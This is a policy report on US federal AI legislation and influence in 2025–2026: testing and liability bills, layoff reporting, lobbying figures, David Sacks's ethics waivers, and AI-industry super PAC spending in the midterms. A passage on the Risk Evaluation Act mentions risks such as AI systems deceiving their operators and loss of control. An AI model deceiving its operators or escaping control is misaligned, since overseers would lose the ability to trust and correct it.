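Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their testing bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), on September 29, 2025. The Senate sent it to Ted Cruz's Commerce Committee. The bill sets out a sequence of duties.

**Who must take part.** The bill covers anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an advanced AI system for commercial use. A system is advanced if its training took more than 10^26 operations, the same general threshold as in Biden's order. Duties can begin before training does, because the bill also defines someone taking steps to start a training run as a developer. The energy secretary may propose a different threshold, but it takes effect only if a joint resolution of Congress approving it becomes law.

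Under this bill, a developer would have to give the Energy Department whatever the program needs when the department requests it. This may include the system's code, training data, weights and details of its design. The department could ask for the weights themselves, while Biden's order asked developers how they protected them.

The department has 90 days after enactment to set up the program. The bill gives developers no fixed filing date, but nobody may deploy an advanced system without complying. "Deploy" means giving access to anyone outside the company, including by publishing the model for free download. A company that uses a model only internally is not deploying it but must still take part in the program.

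Those who refuse face a fine of at least $1 million for each day of a violation, or at least $365 million for a year. The fine applies to withholding information as well as to deploying without complying. The text sets no maximum fine and provides no procedure for contesting a request.

The department then offers classified tests. Its testers try to get around a model's safeguards at least as skillfully as real attackers would, and outside experts assess the model where feasible. They estimate the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include threats to critical infrastructure, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries, deception of the system's operators and loss of control. Some of the definitions are very broad. A loss-of-control scenario includes any case where a system "behaves contrary to its instruction", so a chatbot that writes 300 words when asked for 200 would count. Testers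 would need a narrower definition to produce useful results.

Each participating developer receives a formal report on the risks and safety measures that testers found. The bill doesn't let the department block a model because of a bad report, so a company that hands over everything may release its model the next day even if the model fails every test. Withholding training data does bar a company from releasing its model, even a safe one.

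Within 360 days of enactment, the energy secretary must send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight, and must update it at least once a year. The plan must summarize the test results and recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements. It must also propose ways to monitor the use of AI hardware and suggest any new office, agency or funding that oversight would need. The program must also develop options for managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". It ends after seven years unless Congress renews it.

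Hawley said in 2025 that the bill would inform "Congress and the American people", but the text guarantees a report only to Congress, and classified testing would limit what officials could publish. In 2026 he called the bill "pretty modest", which fits its weak power over releases but not its power to demand information. Officials could later use that information to justify a licensing system, as supporters may hope and opponents fear.

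### The AI LEAD Act

Durbin and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let people sue in federal court when those systems cause harm. Hawley said that parents can sue the manufacturer when a faulty toy car hurts their child, and asked in the Senate Judiciary Committee announcement, "Why should AI be treated any differently?" Supporters of deregulation also say existing law should govern AI, but courts have disagreed about whether software is a product, a question the bill would settle in plaintiffs' favor.

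The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) makes a developer liable in four situations:

- It failed to take reasonable care in designing the system.
- It failed to take reasonable care in giving instructions or warnings.
- The system did not live up to an express promise.
- The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous in a use, or misuse, that the developer could have foreseen.

The last is strict liability, under which a developer pays even if it took all possible care. In every case, the person suing must show that the failure or defect caused the harm. For a careless design, they must usually also prove a reasonable alternative existed, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". A court may infer a defect from the circumstances, which helps people who cannot inspect a model's code.

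The bill would not require developers to warn users about open and obvious dangers, but it presumes that no danger is obvious to a person under 18. Companies could not use their terms of service to waive customers' right to sue. The bill's definition of harm includes physical injury, emotional distress, and damage to finances or reputation.

The bill also covers deployers, the people and businesses that use or operate a system. A deployer is liable if it substantially modifies the system or deliberately misuses it and harm results. It may also have to pay in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction. The sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, adds that the bill would leave stronger state protections in place.

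The bill would apply to lawsuits filed after enactment even if the harm happened earlier. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg warns in *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* that this raises questions of due process and fairness. The objection is strongest for the new strict liability claims, since a developer cannot go back and redesign an old product to meet a new standard. It is weaker where state law already required reasonable care.

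By autumn 2026, two more liability bills had appeared. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed making developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would lower the barriers to lawsuits by third parties against the companies that develop AI (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

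### The Hawley–Warner bill on AI layoffs

The U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), which Hawley and Warner introduced on November 5, 2025, would require publicly traded companies and federal agencies to report how AI affects their staff, but would not restrict how companies use AI. Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, these companies and agencies would tell the Labor Department how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many vacant positions they had decided not to fill. The department would publish the figures within another 30 days. It would also decide which private companies must report, with duties proportionate to their size.

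The bill's coverage of unfilled positions is important because a company can shrink its staff for years without laying anyone off, and young people looking for a first job would feel the effect most. The bill's weak point is that each company decides for itself whether a layoff is "substantially due" to AI and must be reported. Executives who want to impress investors might credit AI with cuts they would have made anyway, while others might avoid mentioning AI. The bill has no penalty clause of its own for false or missing reports.

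In April 2026, Warner joined Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, on a voluntary alternative, the U.S. Senate's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026). AI providers and their business customers could choose to send the Labor Department summaries of the tasks people use AI for, broken down by place and age group. Federal agencies could not hold a refusal against them. Unlike the mandatory bill, this one would let the labor secretary go to court over deliberate misrepresentation.

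The two bills also describe the problem differently. Hawley and Warner began with Amodei's forecast of mass unemployment. The Warner–Budd bill finds that the most immediate effects are on tasks and skills "rather than through the wholesale elimination of occupations". Its data would show where people use AI at work but not how many of them had lost their jobs. A House version of the mandatory bill, the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2026), followed in June.

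### Objections and the sponsors' replies

Cost is the most common objection, and it applies to the government as well as to companies. The specialist blog Chemical Facility Security News points out in its *Review* (2025) that the Risk Evaluation Act provides no new money, and calls the bill "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would be certain to grow into active regulation. Hawley replies that the administration already tests some models informally, which he calls "good", and that he would "put a little more process around it". This answers the charge that the program is radical, but not who would pay for it. Secure computers and skilled testers are expensive, and the department would have to take the money from other work.

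Durbin responds to the worry about innovation by telling companies to "keep innovating, but do it responsibly." His bill argues that unpredictable liability also costs money, especially for small businesses, and that a federal standard would give developers more certainty. That argument would be stronger if the bill replaced state law, but it leaves stronger state protections in place, so a company would still have to follow the rules of each state where it does business.

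A second objection is that the federal government does not understand AI well enough to regulate it. Even Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat who wants mandatory safeguards, worries that Congress has "consistently" fallen short on cutting-edge technology and lacks "depth and understanding" on AI. Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, would therefore have the industry write its own rules first and then have Congress turn some of them into law.

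The sponsors of the Risk Evaluation Act reply that their program is meant to give Congress evidence before it writes permanent rules. The Energy Department is a sensible place to gather that evidence, since its national laboratories have powerful computers and long experience with classified work. But 90 days is little time to set up a program, particularly one that may have to protect the weights of the country's most capable models. Holding those weights would make the department an attractive target for foreign spies. Tillis's approach avoids this problem but lets the companies write the first draft of their own rules, which people who fear regulatory capture want to prevent.

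The sponsors' bills could also help the largest companies. The testing bill's high threshold exempts most small developers, since few can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations. But a startup that substantially modifies a large downloadable model could face the same duties and minimum fine as the company that built it. The AI LEAD Act has no size threshold, and a single lawsuit might put a small company out of business, while a large one can insure itself and pay for years of litigation.

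Durbin and Hawley's bill offers small firms some protection. A business that only uses an AI system can have the case against it dismissed when a solvent developer is in court, but a small developer gets no such protection. The bill's supporters also have their own interests. They include child safety groups, the AI company Bria, and the American Association for Justice, which represents lawyers who bring such suits.

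Trump raised a different objection in September 2026, writing that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown University law professor, partly agreed at a hearing that Hawley chaired on September 30. Ohm said state injury law and the Federal Trade Commission's powers could already support cases against AI companies (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026)). But hacking laws may require proof of intent, which is hard to show when an AI system acts without a person's instruction. Ohm asked Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

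### Where the remedies diverge

Members of this camp often describe a harm in the same words but propose incompatible laws. Hawley, for example, says that people who make a dangerous AI product "should be responsible", but his two liability bills set different standards. His hacking proposal covers reckless design, which generally means that a company knew of a serious risk and ignored it. The AI LEAD Act requires only carelessness for some claims and no fault for others. A hospital attacked by an AI agent might therefore win its case under only one of these standards.

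Officials also disagree about who should do the testing. Hawley and Blumenthal chose the Energy Department and classified evaluations. Trahan said in September 2026 that her bill with Obernolte would place responsibility in the Commerce Department, "out in the open where the public can see it", instead of in the national security agencies. Secrecy protects dangerous findings and companies' designs, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to notice if an agency grows too close to the companies whose systems it tests.

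Officials are most divided over state laws. According to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026), the White House was negotiating in June 2026 to preempt state AI laws in return for a children's online safety act, the NO FAKES Act and federal age verification. The deal would give child safety advocates and performers much of what they want, but it would do nothing for workers, would not establish testing of frontier models, and would take away the state power that DeSantis defends.

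Blackburn's draft resembles that bargain. Its child safety provisions follow the proposed Kids Online Safety Act, and its copyright provisions come from the NO FAKES Act (IAPP's *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights*). She calls it "one federal rulebook", but it would preempt only some state AI rules and let states pass stronger protections (Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, 2026). Companies that want a single national standard would therefore not fully get one.

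The table compares ten officials. All nine senators in it voted in July 2025 to remove the moratorium on state AI laws from the tax and spending bill. Where the last column mentions only that vote, it is evidence that the senator opposed that moratorium, but the senator may still support a different form of preemption.

| Official | Party | Main reason | Preferred instrument | View of state laws |
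|---|---|---|---|---|
| Josh Hawley | Republican | Children and workers; national security | Mandatory testing, liability, layoff reports | Opposes blocking them |
| Richard Blumenthal | Democrat | Unsafe products; national security | Mandatory federal testing | Voted against the moratorium |
| Marsha Blackburn | Republican | Children and creators | Duty of care for developers | Would preempt some but allow stronger protections |
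| Elizabeth Warren | Democrat | Corporate power; cost to taxpayers | Assurances against a bailout | Voted against the moratorium |
| Ed Markey | Democrat | Privacy | Federal study of neural data | Voted against the moratorium |
| Maria Cantwell | Democrat | Unchecked industry power | Federal standards and independent testing | Opposes preemption by a weak federal standard |
| Dick Durbin | Democrat | Children | Product liability | Would keep stronger state protections |
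| Bernie Sanders | Independent | Loss of control over AI | Ban on superintelligence; halt to data center construction | Voted against the moratorium |
| Mark Warner | Democrat | Jobs | Workforce reports, mandatory or voluntary | Accepts preemption only with strong guardrails |
| Ron DeSantis | Republican | State authority; children | State legislation | Defends states' right to regulate |

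## Lobbying, access and appointments

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) points out that campaign money affects who wins elections and that lobbying continues after the winners take office. Companies also host congressional aides on trips and send executives to meet the president, and some investors and executives take government posts. Companies must report their lobbying every quarter, so the public has far more data about lobbying than about private meetings.

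### What companies must report

The Lobbying Disclosure Act defines a lobbyist as someone who is paid to contact officials more than once for a client and who spends at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying over three months, according to *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* by GAO, Congress's auditor. A company with in-house lobbyists need not register if it spends $16,000 or less a quarter on lobbying, according to guidance from the Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House. For an outside lobbying firm, the threshold is $3,500 in income.

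Many attempts to influence officials fall outside these rules. Testifying to a committee and lobbying state or local governments do not count, as Alliance for Justice's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Thresholds 2025 Update* (2025) explains. A chief executive who meets the president a few times a year may never reach the 20 percent mark. A company can also pay for advice on what to tell officials. The defense company TurbineOne hired the lobbying firm Forbes Tate to help with its message on AI, but the firm is not registered to lobby for TurbineOne and so doesn't disclose the fees, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

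Anthropic's (2026) lobbying report for the first quarter of 2026 is typical. It gives total spending of $1.56 million and names seven lobbyists. Three listed earlier government jobs, and one of those three was a White House liaison to the Senate until January 2025. The report also lists the bodies they contacted (the House, the Senate and the White House), subjects such as export controls and AI in health care, and several bills, including the KIDS Act. But a company does not have to state whether it supported or opposed a bill, or how much it spent on each one.

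### How many lobbyists work on AI

In *Generative Influence*, a study for the consumer group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched House lobbying reports for mentions of AI, autonomous vehicles or data centers. They counted everyone who reported lobbying on any of these subjects at least once in a year, then compared that number with the total number of federal lobbyists.

| Year | Lobbyists who reported work on AI | Share of all federal lobbyists |
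|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,311 | 11% |
| 2021 | 1,269 | 10% |
| 2022 | 1,332 | 11% |
| 2023 | 2,210 | 17% |
| 2024 | 3,101 | 24% |
| 2025 | 3,570 | 26% |

The number of AI lobbyists rose by 168 percent between 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 2025. Many lobbyists also took on more AI clients. If each lobbyist is counted once for every AI client, the total rose from 1,672 in 2022 to 6,110 in 2025. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82 percent of the 2025 total. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55.

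The method counts a lobbyist who mentioned AI once in a year of work on hospital funding the same as one who worked on nothing else. It also misses some relevant work, such as lobbying for data centers that a company reports only as "energy infrastructure". Many of the corporate clients, such as Walmart with 28 AI lobbyists and Netflix with 30, mainly buy AI rather than build it. A company that buys AI may want the developer to be liable when the product fails, so companies that lobby on AI don't necessarily want the same policy.

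Tanglis and O'Grady say that the surge in lobbyists "has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI". Their count of lobbyists is weak evidence for this, because Congress also passed no general regulation of AI between 2020 and 2022, when far fewer lobbyists worked on the subject. Lobbying may have mattered more once public demand for rules grew, but showing that would require looking at particular bills.

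### How much the companies spend

Officials and journalists often say that technology companies spent $226,000 a day on lobbying in early 2026. The figure comes from Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026). Issue One, a bipartisan group that campaigns on money in politics, added up about $20 million in lobbying spending from January through March and divided it by 90 days. The total covers nine companies and two trade associations, TechNet and NetChoice. The table gives Issue One's figures for that quarter and the next.

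| Organization | January–March 2026 ($ million) | April–June 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Microsoft | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Anthropic | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| ByteDance (second quarter includes TikTok's US venture) | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Nvidia | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| OpenAI | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Snap | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| TechNet | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| X | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| NetChoice | 0.1 | 0.1 |

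The list leaves out Amazon, which spent $4.4 million in the first quarter, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). That was more than any company on the list except Meta. But the total includes lobbying on every subject. Meta made up about a third of it, and its lobbyists also worked on privacy and children's safety on social media. The $226,000 is therefore a figure for technology lobbying in general, and the amount companies spent on AI rules is unknown.

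Daily averages also depend on which days they include. Issue One reported that eight companies spent $71 million in 2025, or nearly $330,000 for each day Congress was in session. Over all 365 days, the same sum averages about $195,000 a day. Someone who compared the $330,000 with the later $226,000 might wrongly conclude that lobbying had fallen.

The eleven organizations spent $41.8 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, 10 percent more than a year earlier, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Anthropic's spending grew much faster. It spent more than $3.5 million in those six months, compared with $3.1 million in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Some of that increase may have been defensive. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls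 that led Anthropic to take models offline, and the company's lobbyists met officials at Commerce, the Treasury and the White House that quarter.

Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 23 percent more than in the second quarter, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO). That increase implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but Issue One's figures for the same companies add up to only $4.4 million. The two groups evidently counted differently, so POGO's growth rate is more useful than a comparison between its total and Issue One's.

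Bloomberg Government found that outside lobbying firms earned almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. That figure excludes companies' in-house lobbyists. It can also include fees for unrelated work, because firms do not have to divide their income by issue. Bloomberg Government's search terms included "robotics" and "smart glasses".

### What lobbying can be shown to change

Nvidia wanted one specific decision from the federal government, an end to the ban on selling its most advanced AI chips to China. It raised its lobbying budget from $640,000 to $4.9 million, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump several times in 2025. Trump relaxed the ban that July and lifted it in December, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

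The timing fits the idea that Nvidia persuaded Trump, but his administration may have had its own reasons. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, believed that America would win the AI race by having the biggest ecosystem. An official with that view might want Chinese firms to depend on American chips whether or not Nvidia lobbied. Notes or testimony about what Trump and his advisers intended before Huang's visits would help show whether the lobbying changed their plans.

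Copyright owners lobby against AI companies on some of the same questions. The Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government. Its chairman, Mitch Glazier, said there had been "a grand evolution within the administration" on the group's issues between May and December. This suggests that officials hear from more than one side, though the evidence is modest because lobbyists and their clients have an interest in believing that the money worked.

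Issue One makes the more specific accusation that Meta tried to add language to the Kids Online Safety Act giving the industry immunity from lawsuits over child safety and privacy. Anyone with successive drafts of the bill could check whether such language appeared and who removed it. But Congress is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, so outsiders seldom see the drafts that companies send to congressional staff.

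### The Austin trip

In late May 2026 a technology industry nonprofit, the ITI Institute, flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin, Texas, for three days of tours, dinners and briefings. They met executives from Google, Nvidia, Dell and other companies, according to *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026). The institute's parent is the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group that lobbies for a federal law to override state AI laws.

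The guests included senior lawyers for the House Energy and Commerce subcommittee that oversees AI and an aide to Tom Emmer, the third-ranking House Republican. The legislative directors for Ted Lieu and Valerie Foushee, who co-chair the House Democrats' AI task force, also attended. Aides like these draft bills, write briefing notes and advise members on which amendments to accept.

Four days after the group returned, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released their discussion draft with its three-year preemption of state AI laws. The trade group praised it. But the draft was 269 pages long, so most of it must have been written before the aides left for Austin. It would also require outside safety audits of large developers twice a year, although the trade group lobbies for voluntary standards. Lieu, whose aide went on the trip, supports a mandatory "kill switch" for powerful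 models.

The trip is better evidence of access than of influence over the draft. Most advocates get much less than three days with the people who will revise a bill, and consumer groups and families affected by AI rarely have the money to offer anything similar. Any effect would more likely appear in later changes to the bill, such as a weaker audit requirement, than in the text released that week.

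### David Sacks and the ethics waivers

Trump chose Sacks, a venture capitalist and co-founder of Craft Ventures, as his AI and crypto adviser in December 2024. Sacks served as a "special government employee", a temporary post with looser ethics rules than a regular federal job. A criminal law generally bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own finances, but the government can waive it.

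Loizos (2025), in *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service*, explains that Sacks received two waivers, one in March 2025 for cryptocurrency and one in June 2025 for AI. The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar* quotes the March memo, which waived "any conflict of interest" in matters of general applicability to the crypto industry. This let Sacks work on rules for the whole industry while owning parts of it.

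In November 2025 a New York Times investigation, *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025), counted 708 technology investments in Sacks's financial disclosures, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. It also found that Sacks had given technology executives unusual access to the White House and had sometimes recommended policies that went against national security advice. Fortune (2025) reported that Sacks held an AI summit that his own media company co-hosted and Trump headlined.

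The number of AI investments depends on what counts as an AI company. Sacks's filings classify 438 of the holdings as software or hardware companies, but the Times counted them as AI investments because the companies promote themselves as AI businesses. Gizmodo points out that nearly every technology startup has done this in recent years. The number of stakes is also a poor measure of their value, or of how much any one policy would change it.

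Members of Congress had raised the issue well before the Times did. On May 5, 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Office of Government Ethics about the crypto waiver in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). That September, Warren, Representative Melanie Stansbury and six other members, all Democrats except the independent Bernie Sanders, wrote to Sacks to ask whether he had exceeded the limit on special government employees, who may work no more than 130 days in any 365-day period. They called the limit "critical, given the scale of your conflicts of interest" (Warren's office, *Warren, Stansbury, Members of Congress Launch Investigation*, 2025). They also complained that the White House had let him keep investments "in the industries you regulate" (Nextgov, *Democrats launch ethics investigation into AI and crypto czar David Sacks*, 2025).

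Sacks answered the wider criticism on a podcast in December 2025. "I divested hundreds of millions of dollars in positions," he said, and argued that the job had cost him money rather than made him any. He had sold holdings in Amazon, Meta and xAI, according to an NPR report published by The Public's Radio. Sacks added that the Office of Government Ethics had found no conflicts among the venture firm's investments and had approved the waivers. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called them "sham ethics waivers" that lacked objective analysis and worked like an advance pardon.

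The sales count in Sacks's favor, but he and the firm still held more than 400 investments in companies with ties to AI. The ethics office's approval is also less reassuring because, as The Lever reports, Trump had fired its Senate-confirmed director a month before the first waiver. None of this proves that the investments changed Sacks's advice. Ted Cruz and Jared Polis also support a single national framework, and there is no comparable evidence about their finances. Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist who opposed Sacks's policies, told NPR that the conflicts mattered less than "his judgment".

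Sacks later left the post, saying the temporary appointment had ended. By July 2026 Sacks was co-chair of the president's council of advisers on science and technology, according to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026). Trump also named Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Huang, Oracle's Larry Ellison and the investor Marc Andreessen to a White House advisory council. Issue One calls these appointments a form of direct influence over policy. Advisory councils cannot issue rules, but their members can make their case in person, as AI executives also did at a White House meeting in September 2026.

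### Two opposite charges of capture

Officials who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture disagree about what the companies want. Some say large companies pay to keep Congress from acting. After juries in New Mexico and California found against Meta in cases about harm to young users, Senator Josh Hawley said Congress should stop "sticking their hand out to take all the money" from technology companies. Representative Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat, said the White House's AI framework "was written by Big Tech" and noted that the companies were helping to pay for Trump's new East Wing. A White House spokesperson responded by pointing to the framework's section on children's safety and its support for age verification, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Want to Change How Capitol Hill Approaches Tech Regulation* (2026). Those provisions show that the framework includes some regulation,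 but they do not establish who wrote it.

Others say companies use safety as an excuse to seek rules that their rivals cannot afford to follow. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of doing this by spreading fear, and blamed it for state laws that hurt startups. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with a post about the company's cooperation with the Trump administration, as the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* (2026) recounts. By then Anthropic had a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million and had offered its products to all three branches of government for $1. Amodei also argued that Anthropic had protected startups by supporting an exemption for smaller companies in California's safety law, SB 53.

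SB 53's main duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which is a good answer to the claim that the law hurts startups. But Anthropic already published safety policies of the kind the law requires, so complying cost it less than it would cost a large rival without them. Sacks had investments in many of the startups that such laws might affect.

The accusation came up again in September 2026, when some members of Congress told the New York Post that they suspected AI companies of using safety to control the market. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports that James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat who studies technology policy, argued that a company gains from rules that hold back its rivals. His argument and Dickinson's warning about capture are both reasons to check who benefits from a rule,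 but a rule can help its supporters and still protect the public.

### How to tell the charges apart

Lobbying totals cannot show which accusation is true, because companies report their spending the same way whether they want a bill to pass or fail. Tracking individual bills would provide better evidence.

To show that companies bought inaction, an investigator would need to find an official who stopped a bill that had enough support to pass, and who had supported it or had no view on it before hearing from companies. Most AI bills are poor test cases because they would struggle to get 60 Senate votes anyway. The GUARD Act is a better one because the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in April 2026. If a leader who had favored the bill kept it off the floor after companies objected, that would be much stronger evidence than the $226,000 a day spent on lobbying.

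An investigator trying to show that a company wanted to shut out rivals would look at the exemptions and thresholds it requested. A company with that aim would oppose exemptions for small firms, or ask for duties that it already met and its competitors did not. It would probably lose interest in a bill that put the heaviest costs on itself. A company's private requests reveal more than its public statements, and Congress could make those requests easier to check by requiring lobbying reports to state the company's position on each bill.

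AI companies also disagree with one another, which complicates both accusations. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and OpenAI opposed it (The Bitcoin Street Journal, *Anthropic ramps up lobbying efforts as AI firms grapple with regulation*, 2026). In September 2026 OpenAI was the company most supportive of bipartisan talks on a bill in the Senate Commerce Committee. Anthropic was skeptical, as were Democrats and safety groups who said the talks risked letting the industry police itself (Gold and Wu, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, 2026).

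Anthropic spends heavily on lobbying and wants some binding rules, so it is hard to accept the claim by Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The disagreements between AI companies also weaken the idea that strict rules simply serve the largest ones. If SB 53's main effect were to keep out smaller rivals, OpenAI would have had good reason to support it, as Anthropic did, because OpenAI could afford to comply at least as easily.

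## Campaign money and the 2026 midterms

Besides paying lobbyists, AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to industry-linked super PACs and nonprofits ahead of the November 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center.

The donors copied a method from the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024, a crypto super PAC called Fairshake raised a huge fund, spent heavily against a few critics, and helped friendly or potentially friendly candidates in both parties. White (2026) recalls in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake claimed credit when one of those critics, Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, lost his seat that year.

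### The networks and their donors

Leading the Future, the largest industry network, launched in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a single federal law that overrides state AI laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. The Brockmans gave their own money, so the many reports that call the network OpenAI's are imprecise. A CNBC article reposted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu also lists the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and the AI company Perplexity among the donors.

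The network has one arm for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission. The parent group sent each $10 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

Public First launched a few months later to counter Leading the Future. The group, led by former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, supports candidates of both parties who favor stronger safeguards. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, works with three super PACs and had raised $80 million by the end of June (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). In July, the nonprofit announced a $15 million project to win over Republicans and conservatives (Baeza Garcia, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*, 2026).

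Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million and later raised the total to $40 million, on the condition that none of it pay for election campaigning. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million to Public First's super PACs. Even with the condition, Anthropic's gift can increase election spending, because the nonprofit can use that money for public education and spend more of its other donations on elections. The nonprofit does not disclose its donors, so outsiders know about Anthropic's gift only because the company announced it.

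Meta set up its own committees, including the American Technology Excellence Project, and concentrated on state elections. States have written most of the country's AI laws, so state legislative races can matter as much to AI companies as congressional ones. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that one Meta-backed committee spent more than $1.2 million on state-level races in Texas.

Another group, Alliance for a Better Future, promoted AI and backed Republicans. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that Innovation Council Action pledged about $100 million. On the other side, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together mostly attacked candidates they considered too close to the industry. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, reports that Guardrails Alliance gets money from AI workers and teachers' unions.

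Groups announce much larger sums than they spend on candidates. Leading the Future said in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). By mid-August, all AI-focused committees together had spent $55.5 million on federal races (Jenkins, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, 2026). Gage's count for the whole election cycle is $72.3 million. Groups that want more regulation spent $44.4 million of this, almost 60 percent more than the $27.9 million spent by Leading the Future and its allies, which want less. These figures cover spending for or against particular candidates and exclude general advertising about AI and the groups' running costs.

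### What the advertisements said

Many of the ads hardly mentioned AI. Fortune (2026) reports that television ads and fliers from AI and crypto groups only occasionally alluded to those industries in the Illinois primaries of March 2026. An ad for Chris Gober, a Republican running for Congress, did not mention AI explicitly, according to The Texas Tribune. Federal law requires an ad to name its sponsor, but viewers cannot learn who is paying or why from names like "Think Big" and "Jobs and Democracy."

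This approach makes sense if a group mainly wants a member of Congress to be grateful to it. The ad can use whatever message helps the candidate most, and the candidate will still know who paid for it. But if a campaign never mentioned AI to voters, its result is weak evidence of what they think about AI regulation.

Some ads did address AI. In the Kansas Senate race, Alliance for a Better Future promoted AI and warned that politicians like Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit", according to *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). The largest exception was a Democratic primary in Manhattan.

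### Alex Bores and New York's 12th District

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator and former engineer at the data company Palantir, sponsored the state's RAISE Act, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. When Bores ran for the House seat that Jerry Nadler was leaving, Leading the Future made him its main target. The district is heavily Democratic, so the primary would probably decide who held the seat.

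An early ad against Bores said that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", according to WYSU (2026). By June, ads were instead attacking Bores for his support from technology billionaires, including Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted crypto fraudster whose super PAC had spent $100,000 to help Bores in 2022. One ad read, "Is that really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids?", according to News Times (2026). This message relied on voters wanting AI safety and told them not to trust Bores with it. Leading the Future had probably concluded that its case for light regulation would not persuade Manhattan Democrats.

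Public First campaigned on the RAISE Act, saying in an ad that Bores wrote the law to "put real safeguards on A.I. and hold big tech accountable". Another super PAC supporting Bores got most of its money from one Anthropic employee and one OpenAI employee.

Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and that Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge puts the two networks' total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. With other AI-linked groups included, the total is $27 million in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) and nearly $30 million in The Information.

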